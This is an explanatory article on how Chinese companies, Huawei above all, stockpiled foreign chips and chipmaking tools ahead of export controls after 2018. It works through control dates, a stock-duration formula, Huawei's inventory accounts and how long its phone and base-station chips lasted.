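# Stockpiling of chips and chipmaking equipment by Chinese firms after 2018

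## How stockpiling works and how outsiders measure it

Since late 2018, Chinese companies have repeatedly bought foreign chips and chipmaking machines ahead of export controls that they expected or knew were coming. An export control is a government rule that requires a licence to sell certain goods to certain buyers or countries. Officials can refuse the licence, and for the most sensitive goods they refuse by default. Most of these controls are American, but the Netherlands and Japan added their own in 2023.

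Front-running means buying sooner than planned because a restriction looks likely. Goods kept beyond what normal production needs, as insurance against losing supply, are a stockpile. A firm's buffer is the time it can keep operating on its stockpile once supply stops. *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls*, a December 2024 paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes stockpiling as the first tactic China has repeatedly turned to. It is harder to establish how much the buyers stored and how long it lasted, because the companies seldom publish what they have in stock.

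### From design to finished chip

Engineers first design a circuit with specialised software called electronic design automation. Three US-based companies, Synopsys, Cadence and Mentor Graphics, have a combined 85 percent share of that business, according to Bown (2020) in *How the United States marched the semiconductor industry into its trade war*.

The design then goes to a fab, a factory that makes chips on silicon wafers and can cost more than $10 billion. Machines there build up the circuit in layers. A deposition tool lays down a thin film, which is coated with a light-sensitive chemical called photoresist. A lithography scanner projects the circuit pattern onto the photoresist, and an etching tool cuts away the material that the pattern leaves exposed. Other tools implant ions to change how the silicon conducts, or inspect the result, and the cycle repeats many times. A packaging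 plant then cuts the wafer into dies (individual pieces of patterned silicon), tests them and seals them into packages with electrical connections. An AI processor's package also holds high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips beside the processor that supply data fast enough to keep it working.

Chipmakers label each generation of their process in nanometres (nm), and smaller numbers mean more advanced chips. How advanced a fab's chips can be depends heavily on its scanners. Most scanners use deep ultraviolet light (DUV), and immersion models print finer patterns by shining it through a layer of water. The most advanced chips need extreme ultraviolet light (EUV), and no supplier has ever delivered an EUV scanner to China. The Dutch company ASML supplied about three quarters of the world's lithography equipment, by Bown's figures. Three Californian firms, Applied Materials, Lam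 Research and KLA, held more than 40 percent of the overall market for fab tools, and ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron together held another third.

Many companies do only one part of this work. Huawei, which makes phones and telecoms equipment, designs chips through its subsidiary HiSilicon but relied on outside fabs to make them, mainly those of the Taiwanese contract manufacturer TSMC. HiSilicon's designs met only about a fifth of Huawei's demand for chips, and other firms' chips met the rest, according to *U.S. Semiconductor Exports to China* (Khan, 2020). Huawei could therefore lose access to its design software, its manufacturer or the parts it bought from other firms, and each loss would affect it differently.

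SMIC, a Chinese contract chipmaker like TSMC, depends on foreign machines to equip its fabs. When the US government restricted SMIC in 2020, a Commerce Department official said that to produce at 10 nm and below "they certainly would need a U.S. tool" (Export Compliance Daily, *BIS Adds 77 Entities to Entity List, Including China's SMIC*, 2020). SMIC later made 7 nm chips without EUV by exposing the same layer several times on immersion DUV scanners. It had once expected to process hundreds of thousands of 7 nm wafers a month, but CSIS found that it was still in the low tens of thousands in late 2024.

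The memory makers CXMT and YMTC also run their own fabs on imported tools. CXMT makes DRAM, the working memory of computers and phones, and YMTC makes NAND flash, which keeps data when the power is off. Making memory requires EUV less than making processors does; Micron, the leading US memory company, did not plan to start using it until 2025. A memory maker with enough DUV scanners, etchers and deposition tools can get closer to the frontier than SMIC can, so those machines are well worth buying early.

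### What the controls barred

US officials have used several legal instruments, and a buyer's remaining options depend on which one applies. The broadest is a denial order, which cuts a company off from everything under US export jurisdiction. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export-control agency, activated one in April 2018 against ZTE, another Chinese maker of telecoms equipment. ZTE had admitted making false statements about how it disciplined 39 employees involved in earlier violations, according to BIS's *Order Terminating Denial Order Issued on April 15, 2018* (2018). The ban was to run for nearly seven years, according to the law firm Covington's client note *Department of Commerce Activates Denial Order Against Chinese Telecommunications Company ZTE* (2018). BIS ended it after three months, once ZTE had paid $1 billion and put another $400 million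 in escrow.

Exporters need a licence to sell controlled goods to organisations on the US Entity List. Huawei was added in May 2019, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *Addition of Huawei Non-U.S. Affiliates to the Entity List* (2020) confirms that the licence requirement covered every item subject to US export regulations. Chips from fabs in Taiwan or South Korea mostly fell outside those regulations, so Huawei kept buying them. BIS responded with the foreign direct product rule, which extends US controls to goods made abroad with US technology. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Addresses Huawei's Efforts to Undermine Entity List* describes the May 2020 version, which covered chips that foreign fabs made to Huawei's own designs. Huawei could still buy chips designed by other companies until a second rule in August covered those too.

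BIS gave SMIC milder terms, according to Hogan Lovells' *BIS adds 70+ entities to Entity List, including many in China*. It presumed denial only for license applications covering items uniquely needed to make chips at 10 nm and below, and reviewed all others case by case.

In October 2022 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began controlling classes of goods for China as a whole. Its *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022) also distinguished advanced fabs from others. Advanced fabs were those making logic chips, such as processors, with non-planar transistors at 16 or 14 nm or below, DRAM with a half-pitch (half the spacing between repeated features) of 18 nm or less, or NAND with 128 layers or more. The updates of 2023 and 2024 mostly closed gaps. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China*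 (2025) describes how the US company Nvidia scaled back its AI processors to fall just under the 2022 limits, and how BIS then changed the limits. In December 2024 BIS added high-bandwidth memory and 24 more types of tools to the controls.

The allied rules do not single out China. Japan's apply to every destination, according to the introduction to CSIS's *Updated Japanese Export Controls on High-Performance Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment*. They cover 23 items, 11 of them for deposition, according to the International Energy Agency's *Export controls on items for the manufacturing of semiconductors* (2024). The Dutch government's *Government publishes additional export measures for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment* (2023) calls the Dutch measure country-neutral. ASML said the Dutch measure covered the most advanced immersion scanners, in a statement carried by Overclock3D's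 *ASML responds to new Dutch Semiconductor Export Restrictions*.

In the table, "barred" means that a sale needed a licence, except in the case of ZTE, where the order was a ban.

| Date | Control | What it barred | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 15 April 2018 | US denial order against ZTE (ended 13 July 2018) | All goods, software and technology under US export jurisdiction | Covington; Bureau of Industry and Security |
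| 16 May 2019 | Huawei's Entity List entry | All items subject to US export regulations; most foreign-made chips escaped | Bureau of Industry and Security |
| 15 May 2020 | First Huawei product rule | Chips made abroad on US equipment to Huawei's designs, with 120 days' grace for those already in production | U.S. Department of Commerce |
| 17 August 2020 | Second Huawei product rule | Chips made abroad with US technology and bound for Huawei, whoever designed them | Bureau of Industry and Security |
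| 18 December 2020 | SMIC's Entity List entry | US items; denial presumed only for those unique to 10 nm and below | Hogan Lovells |
| 7 October 2022 | US rules for all of China | Advanced AI and supercomputer chips; tools and US staff for advanced fabs | Bureau of Industry and Security |
| 23 July 2023 (in force) | Japanese tool controls | 23 types of advanced fab tools | CSIS; International Energy Agency |
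| 1 September 2023 (in force) | Dutch tool controls | Certain advanced tools, including the best immersion scanners | Government of the Netherlands; Overclock3D |
| 17 October 2023 (announced) | US update | AI chips just below the 2022 limits; more precise tool controls | Congressional Research Service |
| 2 December 2024 | US update | HBM; 24 more types of tools; sales to 140 more listed organisations | Bureau of Industry and Security; CSIS |

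Almost every control in the table left something on sale that a later one restricted. The 2019 listing still allowed sales of foreign-made chips, and the 2022 rules still allowed sales of HBM, so a buyer who studied the gaps could guess what to stockpile next. The Congressional Research Service adds that BIS takes time to write its rules and may signal them to firms in the process. The time between warning and effect varied considerably between controls.

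### How long a stock lasts

A chip in a phone maker's warehouse is a component. The firm puts it into a phone, sells the phone, and the stock is one chip smaller. If use and supply hold steady, the buffer is

T = S / (u - p)

where T is the number of months the stock lasts, S the usable stock, u the number of chips used each month and p the number of replacements that still arrive each month. The stock shrinks by u - p a month, and T is how many such months it can bear.

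In a hypothetical example, a firm holds 12 million chips and uses 1 million a month, so with no new supply its stock lasts 12 months. If the firm halves its use to 0.5 million a month, the stock lasts 24 months. If 0.25 million chips a month also arrive, the stock shrinks by only 0.25 million a month and lasts 48 months. Without the cut in use, the same arrivals would extend the stock from 12 months to only 16, because they would replace a quarter of monthly use instead of half. If arrivals equal or exceed use, the stock never runs out.

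How long a stockpile appears to last is weak evidence of its size. If a company's old chips still turn up in new products four years after a cutoff, it may have bought a very large number, lost most of its customers and so used the chips slowly, or found another source. Other sources include domestic fabs, smuggling and licensed sales. The Congressional Research Service notes that BIS reportedly approved licences worth over $100 billion for exports to Huawei and SMIC between November 2020 and April 2021, though some of those exports may not have been delivered.

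Estimates of S also need care. Usable stock can shrink without anyone using it, because chips for last year's phone may not suit next year's. A product also needs all its parts, so a firm with processors for 24 months and radio chips for six can build complete phones for only six months, unless it redesigns the phone or finds more radio chips. The product's buffer is the smallest T among its parts, and outsiders cannot tell from the total value of the stock which part that is. In a July 2020 report quoted by Bown, the US chip industry's association said that only three of the more than 50 critical chip components in a 5G radio network might be hard to get outside the United States. A buyer in that position would gain little from stockpiling the rest.

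A stock of machines works differently because it adds to what a firm can produce each month for as long as the machines run. The formula still applies to the spare parts and chemicals they consume, which is where a toolmaker's withdrawal hurts, since machines need maintenance. Fujian Jinhua, a Chinese memory company, had just built a $6 billion plant when BIS put it on the Entity List in 2018. Staff from Applied Materials "packed up and left" the same day, according to Khan. Engineers from KLA, Lam Research and ASML soon followed, and Jinhua halted operations in 2019. Because Jinhua was still bringing its tools into service, the case is a poor guide to how long an established fab could keep running without toolmakers' support.

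AI processors are hard to classify as either components or machines. A cloud company that installs them in its own data centre uses them for years, like machines. The HBM that a chip designer buys to build such processors is a component, and each stack is used up when it goes into a package.

### What the records can show

Customs records give a shipment's value, its origin and often the number of units, but they don't identify the final user. A machine imported into China may be going to a foreign company, since TSMC, Intel, SK Hynix and Samsung have all run fabs there. The problem is larger for imported chips, because China makes 90 percent of the world's smartphones, by one estimate that Bown cites, many of them for foreign brands.

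Trade data based on shipping origin can also understate what China buys from US companies. In Bown's data, US exports made up just 5 percent of China's chip imports, but US companies had more than half of their manufacturing capacity abroad, and a US-designed chip from a Taiwanese fab counts as Taiwanese. For tools, the Congressional Research Service puts US exports to China at $6.8 billion in 2021, $5.1 billion in 2022, $4.4 billion in 2023 and $4.2 billion in 2024, and warns that these figures omit sales through third markets. CSIS reports that Chinese buyers acquired a huge stockpile of tools between October 2022 and December 2024, while US toolmakers were moving production out of the United States, so the fall in US exports does not necessarily mean that Chinese firms bought fewer tools.

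Company accounts measure stockpiles more directly, since a balance sheet gives the value of inventories on a given day. A jump before a deadline suggests stockpiling, as with Huawei's before September 2020. But the figure combines scarce processors with cheap connectors and sometimes with unsold phones, and it also changes with prices. It mostly excludes chipmaking tools, which accountants class as equipment rather than inventory.

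Suppliers report their sales by region, and these figures include goods that US export statistics miss, but the region may be where the customer is invoiced rather than where the goods are used. Nvidia's revenue from Singapore rose from under $1 billion in the last quarter of 2022 to nearly $8 billion in the third quarter of 2024, and CSIS doubts that Singapore has enough spare electricity to run that many chips. Some of them may have gone to China, but the accounts don't show how many. Sales records also don't show how a buyer uses a machine. Most etching and deposition tools that work at 7 nm also work at 28 nm, and CSIS quotes analysts at the research firm SemiAnalysis who accuse SMIC of buying tools for 28 nm production and using them for 7 nm.

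A teardown provides the most direct evidence about a single product. Engineers open a device, identify the chips and read the markings, which often include a production date. If a phone built well after a cutoff contains a foreign chip dated before it, that is good evidence that the chip came from old stock. A teardown cannot show how many more of those chips the company has, and one or two phones may not represent the whole production run.

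The remaining evidence comes from anonymous people with inside knowledge. They can explain what company records don't show, such as why a company placed an order or how many months of supply it meant to cover. CSIS relies on industry sources when it says that YMTC, which has been on the Entity List since December 2022, still obtained most US equipment through shell companies. Outsiders cannot check this directly, and industry sources may have a stake in tighter or looser rules. Such claims deserve more weight when customs or company figures support them.

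Even complete import records don't show why a buyer wanted the goods. China's imports of US chips and tools were high in 2020, which Bown interprets as apparent stockpiling. But China had also promised in a trade deal that February to buy more US goods, including chips and tools. Bown thinks the impending export controls were the more likely cause, partly because purchases of these products outpaced those of everything else in the deal. This inference is reasonable, but it is based on timing.

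The timing of deliveries is less reliable evidence of stockpiling for chipmaking tools than for chips. A fab may wait a year or more for a lithography scanner, so a surge in deliveries just before a control takes effect can consist of orders placed long before anyone expected the control. Order dates would distinguish stockpiling from these earlier orders, but they are rarely public. A slump in deliveries after the deadline is weak evidence of stockpiling, because firms that buy early buy less later, but deliveries also fall after suppliers clear a backlog.

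Real expansion is the hardest to distinguish from stockpiling. CXMT's capacity grew from 70,000 wafers a month in 2022 to 200,000 in 2024, according to a trade-press report that CSIS cites, and the company was aiming for 300,000. That growth requires many foreign tools whether or not a ban is coming. CXMT also reportedly began buying equipment for high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in February 2024, shortly after American commentators had suggested controlling it. If CXMT installed those machines immediately, it was buying ahead of controls without building a stockpile, but the import figures would be the same as if it had put the machines in storage.

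## Huawei's buying before the September 2020 cutoff

Huawei began stockpiling foreign components in late 2018 and bought more after the US government put it on the Entity List in May 2019. It then rushed to take deliveries between 15 May and mid-September 2020, when the two Huawei product rules cut it off from almost all foreign-made chips. Huawei's annual reports give the value of its inventories at the end of each year, but evidence of which chips it bought, and how many, comes mostly from press reports that rely on unnamed sources.

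### The first purchases

Canadian police arrested Meng Wanzhou, Huawei's chief financial officer and the daughter of its founder, Ren Zhengfei, on 1 December 2018 at the request of the United States. In January 2019 the US Department of Justice indicted Huawei on charges, including bank and wire fraud, over transactions with Iran, according to Huawei's *Annual Report 2020*. Huawei started buying up chips soon after the arrest, according to sources cited in Nikkei Asian Review's *Huawei builds up 2-year reserve of 'most important' US chips* (2020).

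Nikkei's earlier article *Huawei stockpiled 12 months of parts ahead of US ban*, published in May 2019 just before the listing took effect, suggests a slightly earlier start. Its sources said the preparations had begun more than six months before, which means by mid-November 2018. The arrest may therefore have sped up a plan Huawei already had. The US ban on ZTE in April 2018 is an obvious candidate for what prompted that plan. Caixin's *Huawei Has a Sanction-Proof Pile of Processors, but They Won't Last Long* (2020) cites the ZTE case to explain why later sanctions did not shock Huawei.

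Huawei's accounts are also consistent with an earlier start, though they don't prove it. Its *2018 Annual Report* lists raw materials, which include unused components, at 19.0 billion yuan at the end of 2017 and 35.4 billion at the end of 2018. They grew by 87 percent, while the cost of the goods Huawei sold rose by 28 percent. If raw materials had grown at the same rate as that cost, they would have ended the year about 11 billion yuan lower. Huawei's goods cost it about 31 billion yuan a month, so it could in principle have added the 11 billion in December alone, but its suppliers would have had to deliver roughly a third more than usual at a few weeks' notice. Some of the increase probably came earlier in the year. Huawei may have been protecting itself against supply cuts after the ZTE ban, or making ordinary preparations for 2019, when its revenue from phones and other consumer devices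 grew by a third.

Nikkei's sources said that by May 2019 Huawei held between six months' and more than a year's supply of the components most exposed to export controls, and at least three months' supply of less crucial ones. The buying included optical parts and passive components, such as capacitors and resistors. Huawei had previously bought each component from the world's top one or two makers, but in 2019 it told its buyers to find three or four, according to a source quoted by the technology site Notebookcheck.

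### What the 2019 listing left on sale

The Entity List entry of May 2019 did not cover most foreign-made chips, so TSMC could keep making HiSilicon's designs. Asian memory makers could also keep selling to Huawei, which stockpiled both DRAM and NAND flash. Nikkei Asian Review's sources named the suppliers as Samsung and SK Hynix of South Korea, Kioxia of Japan and Micron of the United States.

One of those sources said that, as a rule of thumb, if Huawei needed 100 units of memory a month, it would order 150 and store the rest. A year of buying at that rate builds a six-month stockpile. The source said memory is suited to stockpiling because it changes less often than processors do.

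US chips were harder to get, and they were the ones Huawei most wanted. Nikkei Asian Review reported in May 2020 that the company had concentrated on server processors from Intel and field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs), chips that the customer can reprogram after manufacture, from the Californian company Xilinx. The server processors were essential to Huawei's cloud business, and Intel and its smaller rival AMD together had nearly 98 percent of the world market. Huawei used the FPGAs in its base stations, the radio equipment that connects phones to a network, and no supplier outside the United States made anything comparable. Nikkei's sources said Huawei had 18 to 24 months' supply of these Intel and Xilinx chips.

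If Huawei started with no reserve in December 2018 and used the chips at a steady rate, it would have had to buy twice as many as it used over the whole period to hold 18 months' supply by the end of May 2020. For 24 months' supply, it would have had to buy about two and a third times as many as it used. For the last year of that period, it could not buy directly from US companies without special approval. The sources said it turned to local distributors and traders, or asked its own suppliers to buy the chips for it. It paid far more than the normal price and got only standard versions, without customisation or technical support.

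The legality of these purchases depended on the chip. The licence requirement covered transfers within a country as well as exports, according to Huawei's 2019 annual report, so buying from a distributor in China did not avoid it. But TSMC made Xilinx's chips in Taiwan, so some of them may have fallen outside the US regulations. The newspaper did not establish which purchases needed a licence.

HiSilicon had meanwhile designed substitutes for both kinds of US chip. One was a server processor called Kunpeng, announced at the start of 2019, and the other was a set of custom chips to replace Xilinx's if those ran out. Industry insiders told Nikkei Asian Review that neither matched the American products, but they gave Huawei a fallback. The product rule of May 2020 took away that fallback, and Huawei was left relying on the American chips it had stored.

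Huawei used the same opening to stock up on one of its own chips, HiSilicon's Tiangang, the most important chip in a Huawei 5G base station. TSMC made the Tiangang on a 7 nm process. It began making more of them in late 2019 and shipped more than two million before the cutoff, according to an October 2020 Bloomberg report carried by TechCentral. The shipment figure comes from one unnamed person, who also said the orders were so large that TSMC's executives wondered whether they had underestimated world demand.

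According to the report, Chinese carriers had built 690,000 5G base stations in about a year, and Huawei had won more than half of their 5G orders in 2020. If Huawei supplied half of the stations and each needed three Tiangang chips (assuming one for each of three antenna units), two million chips would last almost two years. This rough estimate is consistent with Bloomberg's statement that Huawei could keep supplying Chinese carriers through at least 2021.

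### The rush from May to September 2020

The rule of 15 May 2020 allowed a 120-day grace period only for chips already in production. Fortune (2020) reported on 18 May that TSMC had stopped taking new orders from Huawei, its second-largest customer, but would complete orders placed before 15 May and due before September. How many of its own chips Huawei could add to its stockpile therefore depended largely on what it had ordered before the announcement.

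Analysts told Caixin that Huawei had expected tighter restrictions and placed additional orders, enough to meet its needs until the end of 2020. On 18 May Taiwanese media reported a $700 million Huawei order to TSMC, according to Global Times' *Huawei to stockpile more chips as US tightens technology restrictions* (2020). Ma Zhihua, a Chinese industry expert quoted in Asia Business Daily's *Huawei Focuses on Semiconductor Stockpiling During US Sanctions Grace Period*, thought the order would cover about half a year's supply and that Huawei had rushed it through because it expected the new restrictions. At the 2020 exchange rate, $700 million was about 5 billion yuan, or a sixth of the growth in Huawei's raw materials that year. Even if the report is right, most of that growth came from other purchases.

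Chips designed by other companies remained available to Huawei for longer. AMD told Nikkei Asian Review that, on its first reading, the May rule did not change its ability to sell to Huawei. Zhao Ming, the head of Huawei's smartphone brand Honor, told Caixin on 24 May that the company would work with MediaTek, a Taiwanese designer of phone processors. Analysts considered MediaTek's chips at least a year behind HiSilicon's, but they would have kept Huawei in the phone business. The second rule, on 17 August, blocked these sales too. Bloomberg's sources said that it was this ban on ready-made chips that finally crippled Huawei's phone business and forced it to cut production.

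The timing was worst for Huawei's newest phone processor, which was planned for its Mate 40 phones. Analysts then called the chip the Kirin 1020, and Huawei later launched it as the Kirin 9000. TSMC was to make it on a 5 nm process that had entered production only that year and would not reach full volume until year-end, according to analysts at the research firm TrendForce cited by Caixin. Huawei had been able to accumulate memory for more than a year and Tiangang chips since late 2019, but it could get the new Kirin from TSMC only between the start of 5 nm production and mid-September.

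Estimates of how long the various stocks would last differed widely, partly because they covered different goods.

| Reported | Goods | Estimated supply | Who made the estimate | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| May 2019 | Parts most exposed to controls | 6 months to more than a year | Unnamed sources | Nikkei |
| May 2019 | Less crucial parts | At least 3 months | Unnamed sources | Nikkei |
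| May 2020 | Intel server processors and Xilinx FPGAs | 18 to 24 months | Unnamed sources | Nikkei Asian Review |
| June 2020 | Chips of Huawei's own design | At least until the end of 2020 | Analysts | Caixin |
| June 2020 | High-end chips, including those for phones | 12 to 18 months at most | Charlie Dai of the research firm Forrester | Taipei Times (2020) |
| June 2020 | Base-station chips | Until the first half of 2021 | Not stated | Perez, in *Inside China Tech* |
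| October 2020 | Tiangang base-station chips | Through at least 2021 | Unnamed sources | TechCentral |

The estimate of how long Huawei's base-station chips would last rose by at least six months between June and October. Deliveries during the 120 days may explain the increase, since Perez reported in June that analysts saw stocking up before September as Huawei's immediate priority. But Huawei had also told Chinese carriers that its inventory could support construction in 2021 and beyond, and it had a commercial reason to reassure them while they were choosing suppliers.

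No supplier confirmed any of the quantities. When Nikkei Asian Review asked about the stockpiling, Intel, Xilinx and AMD stressed that they complied with US law. Kioxia gave a similar answer, and Samsung, SK Hynix, Micron and Huawei declined to comment. Huawei and TSMC also declined to comment on Bloomberg's Tiangang figure. One of Nikkei's sources was an executive at a Huawei supplier who knew about the stockpiling, but the sources' figures remain uncorroborated, and the only published numbers to compare them with are Huawei's own.

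### What the annual reports show

Huawei is not listed on a stock exchange, but it publishes audited accounts that divide its inventories by stage of production. The table gives the balances on 31 December each year in billions of yuan. The figures in brackets show how many months each balance would cover at that year's cost of inventories sold.

| | 2017 | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
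| Raw materials | 19.0 (0.8) | 35.4 (1.1) | 58.5 (1.5) | 89.2 (2.3) |
| Manufacturing work in progress | 10.8 (0.4) | 17.1 (0.5) | 27.1 (0.7) | 24.9 (0.6) |
| Finished goods | 17.0 (0.7) | 26.3 (0.8) | 52.2 (1.4) | 34.4 (0.9) |
| Dispatched goods and contract work | 21.7 (0.9) | 11.4 (0.4) | 20.5 (0.5) | 12.5 (0.3) |
| Other inventories | 3.9 (0.2) | 4.3 (0.1) | 7.0 (0.2) | 6.3 (0.2) |
| All inventories | 72.4 (3.0) | 94.5 (3.0) | 165.4 (4.3) | 167.3 (4.4) |
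| Cost of inventories sold in the year | 292.6 | 375.6 | 456.6 | 460.0 |

Excluding contract work, Huawei's inventories rose from 2.1 months of cost in 2017 to 2.7 in 2018, 3.8 in 2019 and 4.0 in 2020. The totals, which include contract work, do not show the build-up starting in 2018 or continuing into 2020. Contract work fell by half, probably because Huawei adopted new accounting standards in 2018 and began to report some unfinished customer work separately as "contract assets".

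Huawei's total inventory barely changed in 2020 because raw materials grew by 30.7 billion yuan, the largest increase of the three years, while finished goods fell by 17.9 billion. Huawei agreed to sell Honor that November and moved the remaining Honor assets to a separate line, but these came to only 4.2 billion yuan, including cash and equipment, so they explain little of the fall in finished goods. Having many more parts and fewer finished products at the end of the year is what one would expect of a company that had bought components ahead of a deadline.

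The most quoted figure for Huawei's stockpile is 167.4 billion yuan, or $23.45 billion. Nikkei Asian Review reported it as the amount Huawei had "spent" on stockpiling chips, components and materials in 2019. Caixin attributes the same number to Guo Ping, one of Huawei's rotating chairmen, but as the value of the company's pile of chips and other components, up 73.4 percent on the year. The number and the percentage both match a line in the 2019 accounts called "Inventories and other contract costs", so the figure is the whole year-end inventory balance plus 2 billion yuan of contract costs. It includes 52.2 billion yuan of finished goods, such as phones, and 20.5 billion yuan of dispatched goods and contract work. Raw materials, which included much besides chips, were about a third of the total, at 58.5 billion yuan or $8.2 billion.

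"Spent" is also wrong, because the figure is the value of Huawei's inventories on one day, and the company already held 96.5 billion yuan's worth when the year began. Inventories grew by 70.8 billion yuan ($9.9 billion) during 2019. Raw materials accounted for only $3.2 billion of that, and finished goods for more. Some of the finished goods may also have been insurance, if Huawei built equipment early while it still had the chips. Others may have been phones it was struggling to sell, since its sales outside China had fallen sharply after it lost access to Google's apps. The accounts don't show how much of the increase came from each.

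A better estimate of the stockpile is the value of Huawei's raw materials minus what it would normally hold. If 2017 was a normal year, with raw materials at 6.5 percent of the annual cost of inventories sold, the excess was about 11 billion yuan at the end of 2018, 29 billion at the end of 2019 and 59 billion (about $9 billion) at the end of 2020. The 2020 figure is rough. It leaves out chips inside half-finished products and any that Huawei used between mid-September and December 2020, which lowers the estimate. But it also includes parts that no rule restricted and values chips at what Huawei paid, including distributors' inflated prices, which raises it.

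Huawei's accounts cast doubt on one of the press claims. If the company had at least three months' supply of even its less crucial parts in May 2019, and much more of the others, its raw materials should have been worth more than three months of use. They were worth 1.1 months of the cost of goods at the end of 2018 and 1.5 months at the end of 2019, or 1.7 and 2.3 months including work in progress. The cost of goods includes assembly as well as parts, so the parts would have lasted somewhat longer than these figures imply, though probably not twice as long. Nikkei's sources may have been describing selected components, or suppliers may have been holding some of the goods for Huawei, which would keep them off its balance sheet. The claim of 18 to 24 months' supply of Intel and Xilinx chips does not raise the same problem, because Huawei could have had a large stock of a few parts and still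 had a low average.

### What the stock cost Huawei

Huawei's suppliers financed much of its 2019 inventory build-up by waiting longer to be paid. The amount it owed them rose by 41.3 billion yuan, equal to more than half of the increase in inventories, and it took an average of 91 days to pay, 14 more than in 2018. Its operating cash flow improved despite the build-up. This reversed in 2020, when the amount it owed suppliers fell by 60.8 billion yuan and operating cash flow dropped by 61.5 percent to 35.2 billion. Huawei attributes the drop partly to the fall in payables, along with spending on cloud services and research. Its advance payments to suppliers also tripled, to 8.8 billion yuan.

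Huawei could afford this stockpiling. It ended 2020 with 357 billion yuan in cash and short-term investments, more than twice its inventories. It was paying between 3 and 4 percent on its long-term borrowing, so financing the estimated excess of 59 billion yuan would have cost about 2 billion yuan a year.

Huawei lost far more on parts that it could no longer use. It wrote down inventories by 5 million yuan in 2018, 3.8 billion in 2019 and 11.3 billion in 2020. For both 2019 and 2020, it explained that US restrictions might have made some raw materials and half-finished goods unusable. In 2020 it also set aside 11.2 billion yuan for expected losses on purchase agreements that it could not cancel. Together the two charges for 2020 came to 22.5 billion yuan (about $3.5 billion), or roughly a third of that year's net profit. Huawei also wrote off 2.0 billion yuan of property and equipment, mainly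 because the restrictions had left it idle.

These losses probably came more from a shortage of certain chips than from the ageing of chips Huawei already had. Huawei's accounts don't list the items, but a camera module or circuit board designed for a particular processor loses most of its value to Huawei if the company can no longer get that processor. The May 2020 rule cut off the supply of HiSilicon's processors, and the August rule cut off other companies' processors that Huawei might have used in redesigned products.

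Stockpiled chips could also become obsolete, a risk that varied by business. Sheng Linghai, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, told Caixin that stockpiling made sense for base stations because carriers replace them less often than people replace phones. Paul Triolo of the consultancy Eurasia Group was more sceptical even about network and cloud equipment. He told Nikkei Asian Review that suppliers constantly redesign the chips involved and that the next generation was already on its way.

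The base-station stock also had gaps. Bloomberg's sources said that Huawei had run short of secondary components and was using less sophisticated Chinese parts, which could make the stations consume more electricity. A 5G station already used about four times as much as a 4G one, and Huawei promised to compensate carriers for part of the extra cost. The company had been shipping some base stations without any American components since at least the end of 2019, so it could work around shortages in this business.

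Huawei had no comparable way to replace its phone processors. In September 2020 Guo Ping said that the company had "sufficient" inventory for communications equipment but was still looking for supplies for smartphones. Group revenue grew only 3.8 percent that year, and by March 2021 the phone business was short of chips, according to *Huawei's plan to stockpile chips didn't pay off* (Barrett, 2021). Huawei still held 91.6 billion yuan of raw materials at the end of 2021, slightly more than a year earlier.

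## How long Huawei's stock of chips lasted

Huawei's own phone processors were running short within about a year of the September 2020 cutoff, and after two years they had almost disappeared from new phones. Over the same period, its sales to telecoms carriers fell only slightly. Some chips lasted longer, and a laptop processor that Huawei released in 2023 dated from August 2020. The outcomes differed partly because the businesses used chips at different rates and partly because some could find replacements.

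### What Huawei and analysts predicted

Huawei's executives were confident about network equipment but pessimistic about phones. On 7 August 2020 Richard Yu, who ran the consumer business, said that Huawei's phones "have no chip supply" and that the company would ship fewer than in 2019 (Barrett, 2020). That September, Guo Ping called the stock for network equipment "sufficient" and said that phones had used hundreds of millions of chips a year, according to *Huawei has sufficient chips for base stations in stock* (Lee, 2020). Base stations needed far fewer, so a stock of about two million Tiangang chips could last much longer.

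Guo did not say how long the stock would last. Analysts disagreed about the phone chips but generally expected them to run out after the first quarter of 2021, according to Caixin's *Despite U.S. Chokehold, Huawei Has Enough Chips, Chairman Says* (2020). A telecoms expert quoted in Global Times estimated that Huawei had about 10 million Kirin 9000 processors, used in the Mate 40 phones, and that these would last half a year. Peter Richardson of Counterpoint Research pointed out that this assumed Huawei had every other part it needed for the phone. Others guessed that Huawei had received only 3 to 5 million, according to AnandTech's *Huawei Announces Mate 40 Series*, and Huawei refused to comment. In March 2021 Neil Shah, also of Counterpoint, told Barrett that Huawei's chips would run out that quarter or the next.

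The most optimistic forecast came from Ken Hu, another of Huawei's rotating chairmen, on 31 March 2021. Cha's *Despite Semiconductor Chip Supply Shortage* reports that Hu said Huawei had "stockpiled enough semiconductor chips for two years" and that its inventory could meet the needs of corporate customers. But the claim may partly reflect the translation. Cha also quotes Hu as saying that Huawei had used a lot of cash "to stockpile (inventory) for two years", which could mean that the buying had lasted two years. That would fit the dates, since Huawei began stockpiling in late 2018 and had to stop in September 2020.

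### The decline in phones

Huawei shipped 88 percent fewer phones in 2022 than in 2019. Its consumer revenue, which also includes tablets, computers and watches, fell by 54 percent.

| | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Phones shipped (millions) | 240.6 | 188.5 | 35.0 | 28.1 | About 40 (Huawei's projection) |
| Consumer revenue (billion yuan) | 467.3 | 482.9 | 243.4 | 214.5 | 251.5 |

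The shipment figures up to 2021 come from PhoneArena's *U.S. bans lead to a decline of over 81%*. The 2022 figure is an estimate by the research firm Omdia. Deng reports it in *Huawei faced difficult days as global smartphone sales plunged, executive says*, along with Yu's recollection that annual shipments fell to around 20 million. The 2023 projection comes from CSIS's *In Chip Race, China Gives Huawei the Steering Wheel*. The revenue figures come from Caixin for 2019, Huawei's 2021 accounts and 2022 results, and Asia Economy's *Huawei Surpasses Annual Revenue of 130 Trillion Won* for 2023.

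Part of the drop in Huawei's phone shipments in 2021 came from the sale of Honor, which Huawei agreed to in November 2020 for more than $15 billion. Honor's phones are counted in Huawei's shipments for 2020 but not for 2021. Honor shipped 39.8 million phones in 2021, so the two companies together shipped about 75 million, 60 percent fewer than Huawei shipped in 2020.

Selling Honor also meant Huawei's chips could last longer. In the buffer formula, T = S / (u - p), the sale reduced monthly use, u, without adding to the stock, S. Honor could buy current 5G chips again, and Huawei could keep its own for phones that earned more. CSIS makes the same point about Huawei's sale of its Intel-based server business.

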